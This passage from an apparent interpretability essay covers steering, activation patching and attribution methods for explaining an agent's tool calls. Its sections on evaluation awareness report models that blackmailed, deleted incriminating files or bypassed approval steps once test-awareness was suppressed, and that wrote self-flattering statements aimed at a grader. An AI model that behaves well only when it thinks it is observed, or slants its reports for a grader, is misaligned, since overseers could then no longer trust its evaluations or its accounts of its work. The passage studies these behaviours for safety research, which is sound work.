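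The researcher was about 80% confident that the steering effect was real but only 50% confident in the emotional interpretation. One reason for the lower confidence is that the desperation direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the ineffective decision direction. Their effects may differ because of the emotional content of the part they don't share, or because the two experiments used different layers and steering strengths.

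### Good conduct for an examiner

Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail scenario because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone. Someone who saw only that the final version never blackmailed anyone might credit its values. The main rival explanation of good conduct is evaluation awareness, the model's representation that the situation is a test. This explanation is hard to dismiss because, as noted earlier, models often have that representation without writing about it. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

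Sometimes the model does write that it thinks it is being tested. In one scenario given to Claude Mythos 5, a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. The model called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be, and concluded that it should alert someone without changing the prescription. That is a good decision, but because the model was reasoning about how to behave in a test, it is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real pharmacy.

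Anthropic tested the rival explanation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting each of 14 vectors related to evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features for concepts such as suspicious content and living in a simulation. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. The researchers chose steering strengths that maximized the effect without badly damaging the output. The table shows the highest rate of misconduct that any vector produced.

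| Evaluation | Unsteered runs that mention a test | Misconduct, unsteered | Highest misconduct with awareness suppressed | Misconduct in the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the first evaluation, ten random SAE features of the same size produced no misconduct, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance of that size causes it. Still, 8–9% is the highest rate among 14 vectors, and most of the others produced between 0% and 5%. In the sabotage evaluation, the increase was one or a few prompts out of 50, too few to conclude much from.

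In one case from the first evaluation, the model works for a company and learns that a compliance scan may uncover its misconduct in sharing the company's techniques with students. During a maintenance window, it can delete the incriminating files without leaving a log. Without steering, the model refused, citing its commitment to transparency and its employer's interests, and did not mention a test. After the researchers subtracted a vector that contrasts being tested with having a conversation, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

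In the unsteered response, the model seems to act on a value it states. The steered run suggests that a representation of being tested, which the model didn't put in writing, may also have contributed. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual when it misbehaves in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put it into a mode where it took every available action without considering the ethics, or may simply have impaired its reasoning. Either would lead the model to delete the files even if it hadn't previously spared them to look good to an examiner.

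Suppressing awareness of being tested had a larger effect on an earlier version of the same model, in some cases raising its misconduct above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. The smaller effect on the final version suggests that training had improved its conduct in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

### Later models

Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview with three vectors, for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, it used contrasts unrelated to conduct, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing this awareness moderately increased misconduct in simulated conversations, mainly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6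 did without it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, repeats the experiment with steering a tenth as strong. The researchers chose 200 scenarios, including many in which the model tends to mention a test. Only one vector, the one for behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced mentions of a test and increased misconduct. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that the model could not verify and in bypassing steps that required approval, both of which are close to the disk agent's choice about whether to ask.

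However, the effects of the five control vectors on overall misconduct were sometimes about as large. The steering vector itself contrasts agents that behave differently when nobody is watching with agents that don't, so subtracting it could change how the model represents duplicity rather than whether it represents the situation as a test. Similarly, the vector that contrasts testing with conversation may also make the model friendlier and more conversational. The evidence from Mythos 5 is therefore weaker than a list of significant effects suggests.

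In the transcripts where steering had the largest effects, the model often identified the relevant concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway, or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic takes this to mean that evaluation awareness may contribute more to acting on concerns than to noticing them. If so, an agent could recognise and write about the user's claim on the files in every run, but act on it mostly when it represents the situation as a test.

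More recent models mention tests more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than its predecessors, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that most of the open models it surveys in agentic scenarios almost never mention a test. The direction of the effect on behaviour can also vary. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful prompts when real consequences seem absent.

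### Statements written for a grader

Steering can also show that an agent's statements about its own conduct don't have the cause a reader would assume. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes represented internally that its work would be graded, usually without writing this. In a somewhat different version of the model, Anthropic subtracted vectors for this grader awareness during coding tasks where the model could exploit its grader.

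The researchers measured three habits in the model's messages to users: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, declaring that it had followed the user's instructions, and what they call "virtue signaling" about its own conduct. Suppressing grader awareness made all three less common and lowered the reward the model received for its behaviour. The researchers did not measure other effects, but their impression was that steering mostly changed how the model presented its work rather than how it solved the task.

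This is unusually direct evidence about an agent's stated values. Some of the model's claims that it behaved well depended on a representation of a grader, while its approach to the work apparently did not. The claims may still be true, since an agent that has followed instructions can say so to please a grader. But the claims are weak evidence of why the agent followed its instructions.

Grader awareness was not the only cause of the habits. They became less common when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, even though grader awareness fell only modestly.

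### Telling a value from an examiner

If the disk agent spares the recordings only because it represents the situation as a test, suppressing that representation should make it delete them about as often as an agent with no regard for the user's files would, and suppressing its regard for the files should make no difference. If it spares them only out of regard for the files, the results should be reversed.

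A mixed case is also possible, in which the representation of a test affects the action through the value. Anthropic points out that recognising a test need not lead to strategic deception, as it might remind the model of its ethical principles. In that case, suppressing either evaluation awareness or the model's regard for the files should increase deletions, and strengthening evaluation awareness should have little effect once that regard is suppressed.

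| Why the agent spares the files | Suppress test awareness | Suppress regard for the files |
|---|---|---|
| Only because of the test | Deletions rise | No change |
| Only from regard for the files | No change | Deletions rise |
| The test reminds it of its values | Deletions rise | Deletions rise |

The experiments on Claude models suppress only the models' awareness of being tested, and they show that this awareness explains some good conduct in some scenarios. Even with the most effective vector, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well on more than 90% of the prompts, so if the suppression was complete, most of the good conduct has another cause. That cause could be a value, but it could equally be a trained habit of refusing anything that resembles destroying evidence.

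Suppression may not remove all of a model's evaluation awareness. Anthropic measured this awareness in Mythos 5 with probes, with NLAs and by asking the model afterwards, and the three measures agreed only weakly. Either some of the measures are poor, or a model can represent a test in several ways. If it can, a vector that removes one representation may leave the others. A model that mentions tests less often after suppression may still be aware of them, because models often don't mention this awareness.

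Changing the prompt can partly check whether an agent behaves well because it suspects a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated a model's evaluation awareness, even in capable models, and that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario. If an agent still spares the files when a more plausible task has reduced its suspicion, and also when steering has, the two results together are stronger evidence against that explanation than either is alone. Some extreme scenarios may be impossible to make plausible enough. A message from another AI explaining how to escape its security controls would look suspicious even if it were real.

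### What an artificial push can show

A sceptic can object that all these experiments show what an agent does when someone tampers with it, without establishing why it acts as it does normally. Similarly, an electrode can make a person's arm move without showing why the person usually moves it.

The size of the push matters. Sofroniew and colleagues got their main blackmail results with vectors 5% as long as the residual stream, far shorter than Yap's tool-use vector. But 5% can still be a lot in a single direction. If a network's activations varied equally in 10,000 dimensions, the typical variation along any one direction would be 1% of the total length, so a 5% push would be five times the typical variation. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so researchers need to compare the push with the activation values the agent reaches along the same direction when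 it runs without steering.

Subtracting a vector shifts the activations by the same amount whether or not the representation is active, so it can push them past zero towards the opposite representation instead of just removing the original. An agent steered away from "this is a test" may end up with an unusually strong representation of an ordinary chat. The same vector can also have a stronger or weaker effect inside an agent's harness than in a chat, so a steering strength calibrated in one may be wrong for the other.

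Runs without steering provide a better reply to the sceptic. In the coding sessions, the emotions that increased destruction when the researchers added them were also more active before the model's own destructive actions. In the blackmail scenario, Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt 50 times each. The versions that led to more blackmail had more "desperate" activation and less "calm" activation, even before the model began to reason. These are correlations, and something else in the prompts could cause both the emotion and the act. But combined with steering that works in both directions, they make it likely that the states play some part in ordinary behaviour.

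For evaluation awareness, the match between steering effects and natural variation is much weaker. Anthropic checked whether four features for artificial or suspicious content predicted misalignment in 1,000 responses from the earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did slightly better than chance. Suppressing these representations can change what the model does, but their natural variation accounts for only a small part of the difference between aligned and misaligned responses.

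## Activation patching on tool calls

Activation patching is less artificial than steering, because it copies in activations that the same model computed on a different input. The published experiments closest to the disk example use it to study whether a model calls a tool, which tool it calls and whether it asks a question first. None of them tests a value, but they suggest how such a test would have to work.

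### How patching works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. For the disk agent it could look like this:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different actions. In one, the recordings belong to the user, and the agent asks. In the other, they are leftovers from an automated test, and the agent deletes them.
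2. Run the model on the first prompt, the source, and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second prompt, the destination, but at one layer and token position replace the activation with the saved one. The later layers compute from it as usual.
4. Measure how far the action moves towards the source run's action.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If h(ℓ, q) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position q, step 3 sets

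h_patched(ℓ, q) = h_source(ℓ, q)

and leaves the other positions at that layer alone. A common score for step 4 uses z, the log-odds of asking over deleting:

recovery = (z_patched − z_destination) / (z_source − z_destination)

If z is 3 in the source run, −1 in the destination run and 1 after the patch, recovery is 0.5.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. Patching can't detect any part of the computation that treats both prompts alike. If the deletion tool requires confirmation in both of the disk agent's prompts, no patch between them will show what that rule does.

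The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the run where the agent asks into the run where it deletes tests whether that activation is enough to make the agent ask, and copying the other way tests whether the agent needs it in order to ask. Suppose the agent asks only if it represents both that the files belong to the user and that deletion is permanent, and the two runs differ in both. Then inserting either representation alone does nothing, while removing either one stops the agent from asking. If either representation is enough by itself, inserting one makes the agent ask, and removing only one does nothing.

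Ablation also tests necessity but doesn't need a second prompt. The researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks how the agent's behavior changes. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, because zero is an arbitrary value, and generally prefer patching to both. An ablation removes all the information in the activation, including the language of the text and the format of a tool call, so if the agent stops asking, the cause may have nothing to do with files.

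### Layer, position and metric

Some patches succeed by construction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that copying a layer's activations at every position from one prompt to another of the same length reproduces the source run's output exactly, because the later layers take no other input. Copying only the last layer's activation at the final position does the same, because that activation alone determines the next token. We therefore learn nothing about the model from a perfect score at either site. The informative results come from copying only part of a layer, or from finding how early in the network a single position is enough.

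Researchers can count how often the action flips or measure how far the log-odds move, and the two measures can give different results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that a component can shift the log-odds halfway in every run without flipping a single answer, although three such components together would flip it. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) ablated attention heads in coding agents that had to find the right place in a program. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this changed the logit but not the first action. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it reduced correct first actions by 0.17 more than ablating random heads did. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, every set of heads that affected the logit was also necessary for writing any tool call, so the researchers could not separate a specific effect from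 general damage.

How researchers make the two prompts differ can also change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing tokens with other real tokens, and presents tentative evidence that some alternatives make the model behave abnormally.

A patch can also be narrower than a whole activation. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces only the activation's position along v:

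h_patched = h_destination + (v·h_source − v·h_destination) v

Patching only the component of the activation along v leaves the rest unchanged. This resembles steering, except that the source run determines the size of the change. It may give a more specific answer than whole-state patching, since a whole activation carries many kinds of information at once, but it brings risks that whole-state patching avoids.

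### Where a model settles on a tool call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied whether a model calls a tool or answers in text. In their main model, Qwen3-8B with written reasoning turned off, a tool call begins with a special marker, so the first token shows which option the model chose. They built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. The model calls its tool when asked to "write" a function but answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect.

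They then copied activations from "write" prompts into the matching "discuss" prompts, one layer and position at a time. In early layers, copying the activation at the verb caused the model to make a tool call. In later layers, copying had this effect at the final position of the prompt, where the model predicts its first token. At layer 24 of 36, copying the activation at this final position produced a tool call on all 200 held-out prompts. Copying it at the last layer would have guaranteed this result, so the finding is that the choice is already complete at this position 12 layers earlier.

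Gong and colleagues averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a "tool-call vector". Adding it made the model call the tool on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts. The vector also worked on web searches, database queries and emails after the researchers rescaled it for each domain. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced calls in 70% of turns where the model would otherwise have written text. A random vector of the same length stopped 1.5% of calls and produced none. Patching the whole activation gave similar results in six other models, with recovery between 93.5% and 100%.

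*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) independently found a direction that moves the tool-call rate from near 0% to over 90% without favouring any particular tool. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* also increased and decreased tool use, but found that different types of tool have largely distinct internal signatures, so the encoding may be less uniform across tools than the first result suggests.

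*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering a model from one tool to another depends on a single direction, the row of the output layer that raises the score of the first token in the tool's name. In the last layer, removing the part of the steering vector that lies along this direction left at most 2 successful switches out of 210. In the middle layers where steering worked best, 92% to 100% of the switches survived the same removal, so some of the choice takes place before the model starts favouring a particular word. An early abstract of the paper said that the effect concentrates along the output direction, but the revised version confirms this only for the last layer.

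Wu and colleagues took pairs of requests that call for different tools and copied the difference between their final activations, either in full or only along the steering direction. Across 29 layers in five models, copying only along the steering direction produced 30% to 84% of the full effect. The rest of the difference therefore also affects which tool the model chooses, so the choice does not lie along a single direction.

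A last-layer intervention can also set only the first token of a tool's name. In eight models, steering at that layer never switched the call between tools whose names began with the same token, such as from "get_weather" to "get_news". If the disk agent's tools were called "file_archive" and "file_delete", this method could miss the most important difference, which is whether the agent archives a file or deletes it.

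### The decision and the reason for it

These studies locate the agent's decision but don't identify the reason for it. An agent might ask out of regard for the user's files, to avoid complaints, or because it is following the tool's description. In each case it has to write the same first tokens, so its activations near the output may be practically identical. Copying such an activation into another run would make the agent ask there too, regardless of the original reason.

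The tool-call vector transfers broadly, which supports this reading. Gong and colleagues derived it from a contrast between verbs, but it also controls calls when the user only mentions that they haven't done something yet. Because the vector works across different prompts, it provides little evidence about what prompted a particular call. Gong and colleagues accept that explicit and implicit requests may produce the same state in different ways. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching in general as a way to find where a signal takes effect, which need not be where it originates.

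To find the reason for a decision, researchers have to work backwards from it. Gong and colleagues partly did this for a model's decision to call a tool. With a neutral request, the model's average probability of calling the tool was 0.85, mostly because of the part of the prompt that shows the format of a tool call. With a "discuss" request, the probability fell to 0.004. Just before layer 24, features that were more active on "discuss" prompts made the call less likely, and some of them seem to represent that no tool is necessary. When the researchers removed the output of the five most influential of these features, the model called the tool on 25.5% of "discuss" prompts.

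The disk agent's restraint could work similarly, with tool descriptions making deletion the default and a representation of the user's claim suppressing it. If so, the state at the final position would show only that something had suppressed the deletion, and the researcher would need to patch earlier to learn what had suppressed it.

### Asking or acting

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies the choice most similar to the disk agent's. An agent sees a short request, such as shipping the draft addressed to Sam, and a workspace with three items. It must either act on an item or ask one question. Each request comes in two versions with identical wording, one where a single item fits and one where several do. When only one item fit, four of the five models asked a needless question in more than 80% of cases, while Phi-4 did so in 36%.

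For each model, they trained a probe to predict whether the model would ask or act, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. They then took runs in which the model was about to ask and changed only the activation's position along the probe's direction. The mild change moved it to the average for runs in which the model acted. The strong change moved it past that average by the distance between the two groups.

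| Model | Questions that became actions, mild change | Strong change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% |

The large effects mostly depend on activation values beyond those typical of runs in which the model acts. This brings back part of the problem with steering. Random directions changed no decisions at these sites, but the researchers tested them only with the mild procedure. The actions were still sensible, and in Qwen, 95% of the patched runs acted on the correct item.

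The researchers also tested whether models ask needless questions because they represent the request as ambiguous. In the four models that asked most, a second probe usually placed the needless questions on the "clear" side, almost as far from the boundary as the direct actions. In Qwen and Gemma respectively, pushing this representation further towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 questions and none of 76. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" produced a question in none of 13 and one of 12 runs that would otherwise have acted. These last two samples are too small to exclude a moderate effect, since the upper confidence limits are 23% and 35%. All these patches also act at the last token, so the representation could have influenced the decision at an earlier position. In Phi-4, by contrast, the representations were much closer to "ambiguous" when it asked a needless question.

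*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a similar difference in agents that move files. At the last token before a command, a direction estimated from the action recovered most of the effect of copying the whole activation, while directions used to read out the state of the task recovered at most 0.02.

Zavattari and colleagues' control for style is another reason for caution. They built a direction from two instructions, always ask and never ask, and applied it in the same mild way. In Qwen, it changed 5 of 74 decisions, while the probe's direction changed 15. In Gemma, it changed all 76, while the probe's direction changed 9. A direction that seems to represent a considered choice to ask may overlap heavily with a habit of writing questions.

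### Two grid worlds where patching mostly failed

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gpt-oss-20b moves through a maze drawn in text, collecting a key to open a door on its way to a goal. It reasons at length before each move. The researchers measured its decisiveness, meaning how strongly it favoured one of the four moves at a given point in its reasoning. They could predict decisiveness from the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.771, compared with 0.644 from the length of the reasoning and 0.371 from the position within it.

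They then tried to change the move by editing those activations.

| Intervention on the last 12 reasoning tokens | Move changed to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Steering towards a move | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Patching a low-dimensional subspace | 0% |
| Copying the whole state from another run | 20.8% |

Copying the whole state changed the move in 25% of cases, and most of the changes went the intended way. This effect is real but small for a patch that replaces everything at those positions. Skipping part of a layer, which doesn't target any particular move, changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases.

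The agent may still use these activations. The probe predicted how decided the agent was, not which move it favoured, so the same site may not control the move. The researchers also had no direction known to work in this model, so they could not confirm that their method could succeed. They describe the edits as limited control, not as proof that the information is unused. Edits to the agent's written reasoning were much more effective.

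Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used the same model in simpler mazes. Their probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, and 82.5% of its moves were optimal according to that map. To test whether the map causes the moves, they built pairs of 7 × 7 mazes that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the two mazes had no optimal move in common and the model moved optimally in both. They then copied activations between the two mazes, in both directions, at four sites: all the maze tokens, only the changed squares, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it.

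Copying activations at layer 7, 15 or 23 alone did not change the move in any of 456 runs. Copying them at all layers always changed it, but according to the main text, only at the maze tokens or at the token just before the move. In 144 control runs, where both mazes required the same move, patching never changed it.

Arghal and colleagues infer that the information behind the moves is spread across layers. They may be right, but the success of the all-layer patches is weak evidence for this. Replacing the activations of the maze's tokens at every layer is nearly the same as giving the model the other maze, and replacing those at every layer just before the move includes the last layer, which alone determines the next token. The failure of the single-layer patches is more informative. A patch at one layer leaves the earlier layers' activations in place, so information about the original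 maze can still reach other positions.

Written reasoning may also explain why patching did so much worse here than in Gong and colleagues' experiments, where the model answered immediately. An agent that has reasoned for hundreds of tokens has often settled on its action well before it stops. In the median case in the first grid world, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. After a patch over the last few tokens, the model can still read all the earlier text. Most agents reason before they act, so the clean results from single-token decisions may not apply to them.

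### How a patch can mislead

Ablations can hide a cause because other components compensate for the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer during factual recall led another to increase its effect. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda note that other components typically compensate for about 70% of the effect, and that the remaining 30% is usually still visible. If an agent already asks nearly every time, however, 30% of a modest effect may not be visible in its actions. The researcher should therefore also measure the log-odds, and repeat the ablation with likely substitutes removed.

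Subspace patches have the opposite problem, since they can produce an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero. Only the third carries the input through to the output. In a destination run with x = 1, h = (1, 0, 1), and in a source run with x = 5, h = (5, 0, 5). Copying the first two units in full from the source to the destination gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between those units gives (3, 2, 1) and changes the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which makes it seem as if the patch had found where the network stores x.

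They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers trained a single direction in part of layer 8 to make the model answer "John" instead. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7%, whereas copying the whole activation at the same place increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

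Tanyel and Ayvaz report that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation, and offer a more general one. For small changes, the effects of patching separate parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. If the whole moves the output by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. A training method that rewards larger effects will pick out parts that have a larger effect than the whole. Distributed alignment search is a popular method of this kind, and on one benchmark the directions it found had a median effect two to three times that of the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the method but changed its training target to the effect the network actually produces, most of the excess disappeared.

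Researchers can check for this with little extra work by reporting the whole-state patch next to any subspace patch. The tool-call vector does well on this check because adding it raised the marker's logit by 1.03 times the original gap between the two kinds of prompt, which leaves almost no excess to explain.

A whole-state patch can still mislead by carrying the action itself. If the model has already settled on asking a question in the source run, the activation may contain "ask a question next" along with anything about the user's files. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) uses a test that can separate the two. The researchers copy an activation from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly into prompts where the constraint applies and prompts where they have removed it. They count the patch as specific only if it shifts the log-odds by more than 1 where the constraint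 applies and by no more than 1 where it has been removed. A copied instruction to ask would shift the log-odds in both kinds of prompt.

### An experiment on the disk agent

In the studies above, paired prompts differ in things like a verb, the contents of a workspace or a square in a maze. To test a value, the two prompts have to differ in that value and in as little else as possible.

One prompt could include the developer's sentence "What people store here is theirs, and their wishes about it matter." The other would replace it with a sentence about how the files are stored, with the same number of tokens. Neither sentence should mention asking or deleting, because the patch might then transfer an instruction. *Weight Patching* warns that changing an instruction can change the task itself, so the researcher should write many versions of both sentences, use some to choose the patching site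 and test it on the rest. After the sentence that differs, both runs replay the same transcript, including the nearly full disk, the folder listing and any written reasoning, up to the point where the agent writes its next tool call.

The best place to patch is probably the tokens that name the recordings in the folder listing. Their text is identical in both runs, so their activations differ only because of what the model computed from the earlier sentence. The researcher would first find the layer at which patching the final position starts to transfer the choice between asking and deleting, and then patch the recording names only in earlier layers. If copying one layer does nothing, as in the mazes, the next step is to copy several adjacent layers at the same tokens.

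The outcome is the tool call. The researcher lets the agent finish writing it, counts questions, deletions and malformed commands separately, and also records the log-odds. Unless otherwise noted, the table lists patches into runs without the value sentence.

| Activations copied | Result if regard for the files matters | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| From a run with the value sentence | Fewer unasked deletions | No role for this site |
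| From a run with the value in new words | Fewer unasked deletions | The first patch carried wording |
| From a run with a sentence about punctuality | No change | Any statement of values has this effect |
| From a run told always to ask questions | Questions about harmless steps too | The value patch may carry a habit of asking |
| From a run with the value, into one where nobody owns the files | No change | The patch carries the action |

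The researcher should also copy activations from runs without the value into runs with it, which takes a larger sample. In the earlier invented example, inserting the value's representation cut unasked deletions from 40% to 22%, while removing it raised them from 4% to 10%. An 80% chance of detecting each difference at the 5% significance level requires about 100 runs per condition for insertion and about 280 for removal.

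To connect the result to a stated value, the researcher would repeat the patch in a separate session with the same folder listing, where the user asks how the agent treats people's files. If the patch changes both this answer and the tool call, and the controls change neither, that would be much better evidence of a common cause than the steering studies provide. The researcher would still have to repeat the experiment in runs where the user could never find out what the agent did, to rule out that the agent was trying to avoid complaints.

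The tests above are for values that come from a prompt. For a value that comes from training, *Weight Patching* suggests comparing two versions of a model that read the same text. A researcher could copy activations from a version trained to respect users' files into one without that training. A difference in wording then couldn't explain the result, but the copied activations would have to play the same role in both versions. Anthropic found that the effects of features often changed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which is a reason to check this assumption before relying on it.

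## Attribution: tracing an action back to its causes by gradients

In a patching experiment on the disk agent, researchers have to guess where to patch, and each further guess requires another run of the model. Gong and colleagues split the computation in just four layers of Qwen3-8B into 655,360 features, far too many to patch one by one on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once. The estimates are rough, so researchers mostly use them to decide which patches to actually run.

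### The linear estimate

Let M be the outcome, here the log-odds of asking over deleting. Let a be a component's activation in the destination run and a′ its activation in the source run. Exact patching measures M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching, as Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define it, replaces this with

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M

The gradient ∇M, measured at the destination run, is the rate at which M changes with each number in the activation. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from a to a′.

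Suppose the disk agent has a component u that tracks the user's claim on the files and a component p that tracks whether deletion is permanent, and that

M = −4 + 2u + 4 · min(p, 1)

The last term saturates (stops growing) once p reaches 1. M is −1 in the destination run, where the agent deletes, and 3 in the source run, where it asks.

| Component | Destination | Source | Gradient | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
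|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| p | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 |

The estimate for u is exact because M is linear in u. The estimate for p is four times too large because M stops changing a quarter of the way through the swap.

Patching in the other direction causes a more worrying error. If the researcher starts from the run where the agent asks, p is 2.5 and its gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although the real patch would lower M by 2. A representation that strongly restrains an agent can get a score of zero because it is so strongly active.

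The method takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, count two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, regardless of the number of components. The number of runs for exact patching grows with the number of prompts times the number of components (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). With 300 prompts and 1,000 components, exact patching takes 300,000 patched runs, while attribution takes 600 forward and 300 backward passes.

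### How far off the estimates are

In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated effects correlated only weakly with exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. For one outlying connection, the response flattened during the swap, as it does for p.

Attention can cause the opposite error. If an attention head gives a position almost no weight, small changes barely affect that weight, so the gradient at the starting point gives little indication of what a larger change would do. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that a weight of α becomes large only after the score behind it changes by about log(1/α), which is roughly 7 for a weight of 0.001.

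Zhang and Wang compared estimated and true effects in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, because the estimate was 4.4 times too small. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to a patch. Trying to correct the error using only the curvature at the patched component raised it above 750%.

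Researchers can improve the estimate by averaging the gradient at several points along the swap, a method called integrated gradients. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) applies it to refusals. At four evenly spaced points between 0.5 and 2.5, the gradient for p is 4, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so the estimate becomes 2, which is correct. Zhang and Wang instead add a term for the curvature of the whole network. Calculating this term in five steps reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B on a name-completion task from 19.8% to 3.5%, but calculating it in a single step increased the error for a smaller model from 22% to 47%.

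Running a few exact patches also helps. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. They patched a sample of components exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

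A check of attribution on one model may not hold for another. Wulff and Cangelosi studied two models that control robots and found that attribution closely tracked exact patching in one but not in the other. Anyone using gradients on a new agent should therefore compare some of the estimates with real patches on that agent.

### Choosing features to test

The same calculation works for SAE features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active at strength fᵢ, the estimated effect of removing it is −fᵢ(dᵢ · ∇M). A feature gets a large score only if it is active and the outcome is sensitive to its direction, and neither a probe nor a label measures that sensitivity.

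Anthropic used gradients this way in some of its work on Claude Mythos Preview to find SAE features that causally affected the model's output. The SAE covered a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, so this search could not find a value represented only in other layers. For the steering experiments on destructive commands, the researchers instead picked features whose interpretations looked relevant. That approach can miss features nobody thinks to try, which a gradient search might find.

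But gradients can also miss features that matter. In the case where the model searched for credentials, both adding and subtracting the unsafe-code feature reduced the search. The unsteered model was therefore probably near a peak, where the gradient is close to zero. Ranking features by gradient could have missed this one, even though steering it in either direction can stop the behaviour.

Gong and colleagues used a score that takes little compute to pick out features, then removed those features to test their effect. They scored each feature by multiplying the difference in its activation between "write" and "discuss" prompts by how far its direction points along the tool-call vector. This is the attribution formula with the tool-call vector in place of the gradient. Removing the five features that scored highest for suppressing calls brought back tool calls on some "discuss" prompts.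 Removing random features from the same layers left the call rate at 2.5%, close to the original 3.0%. So the score picked out features with a real effect, though removing them closed only 9% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt along the tool-call vector.

### Attribution graphs

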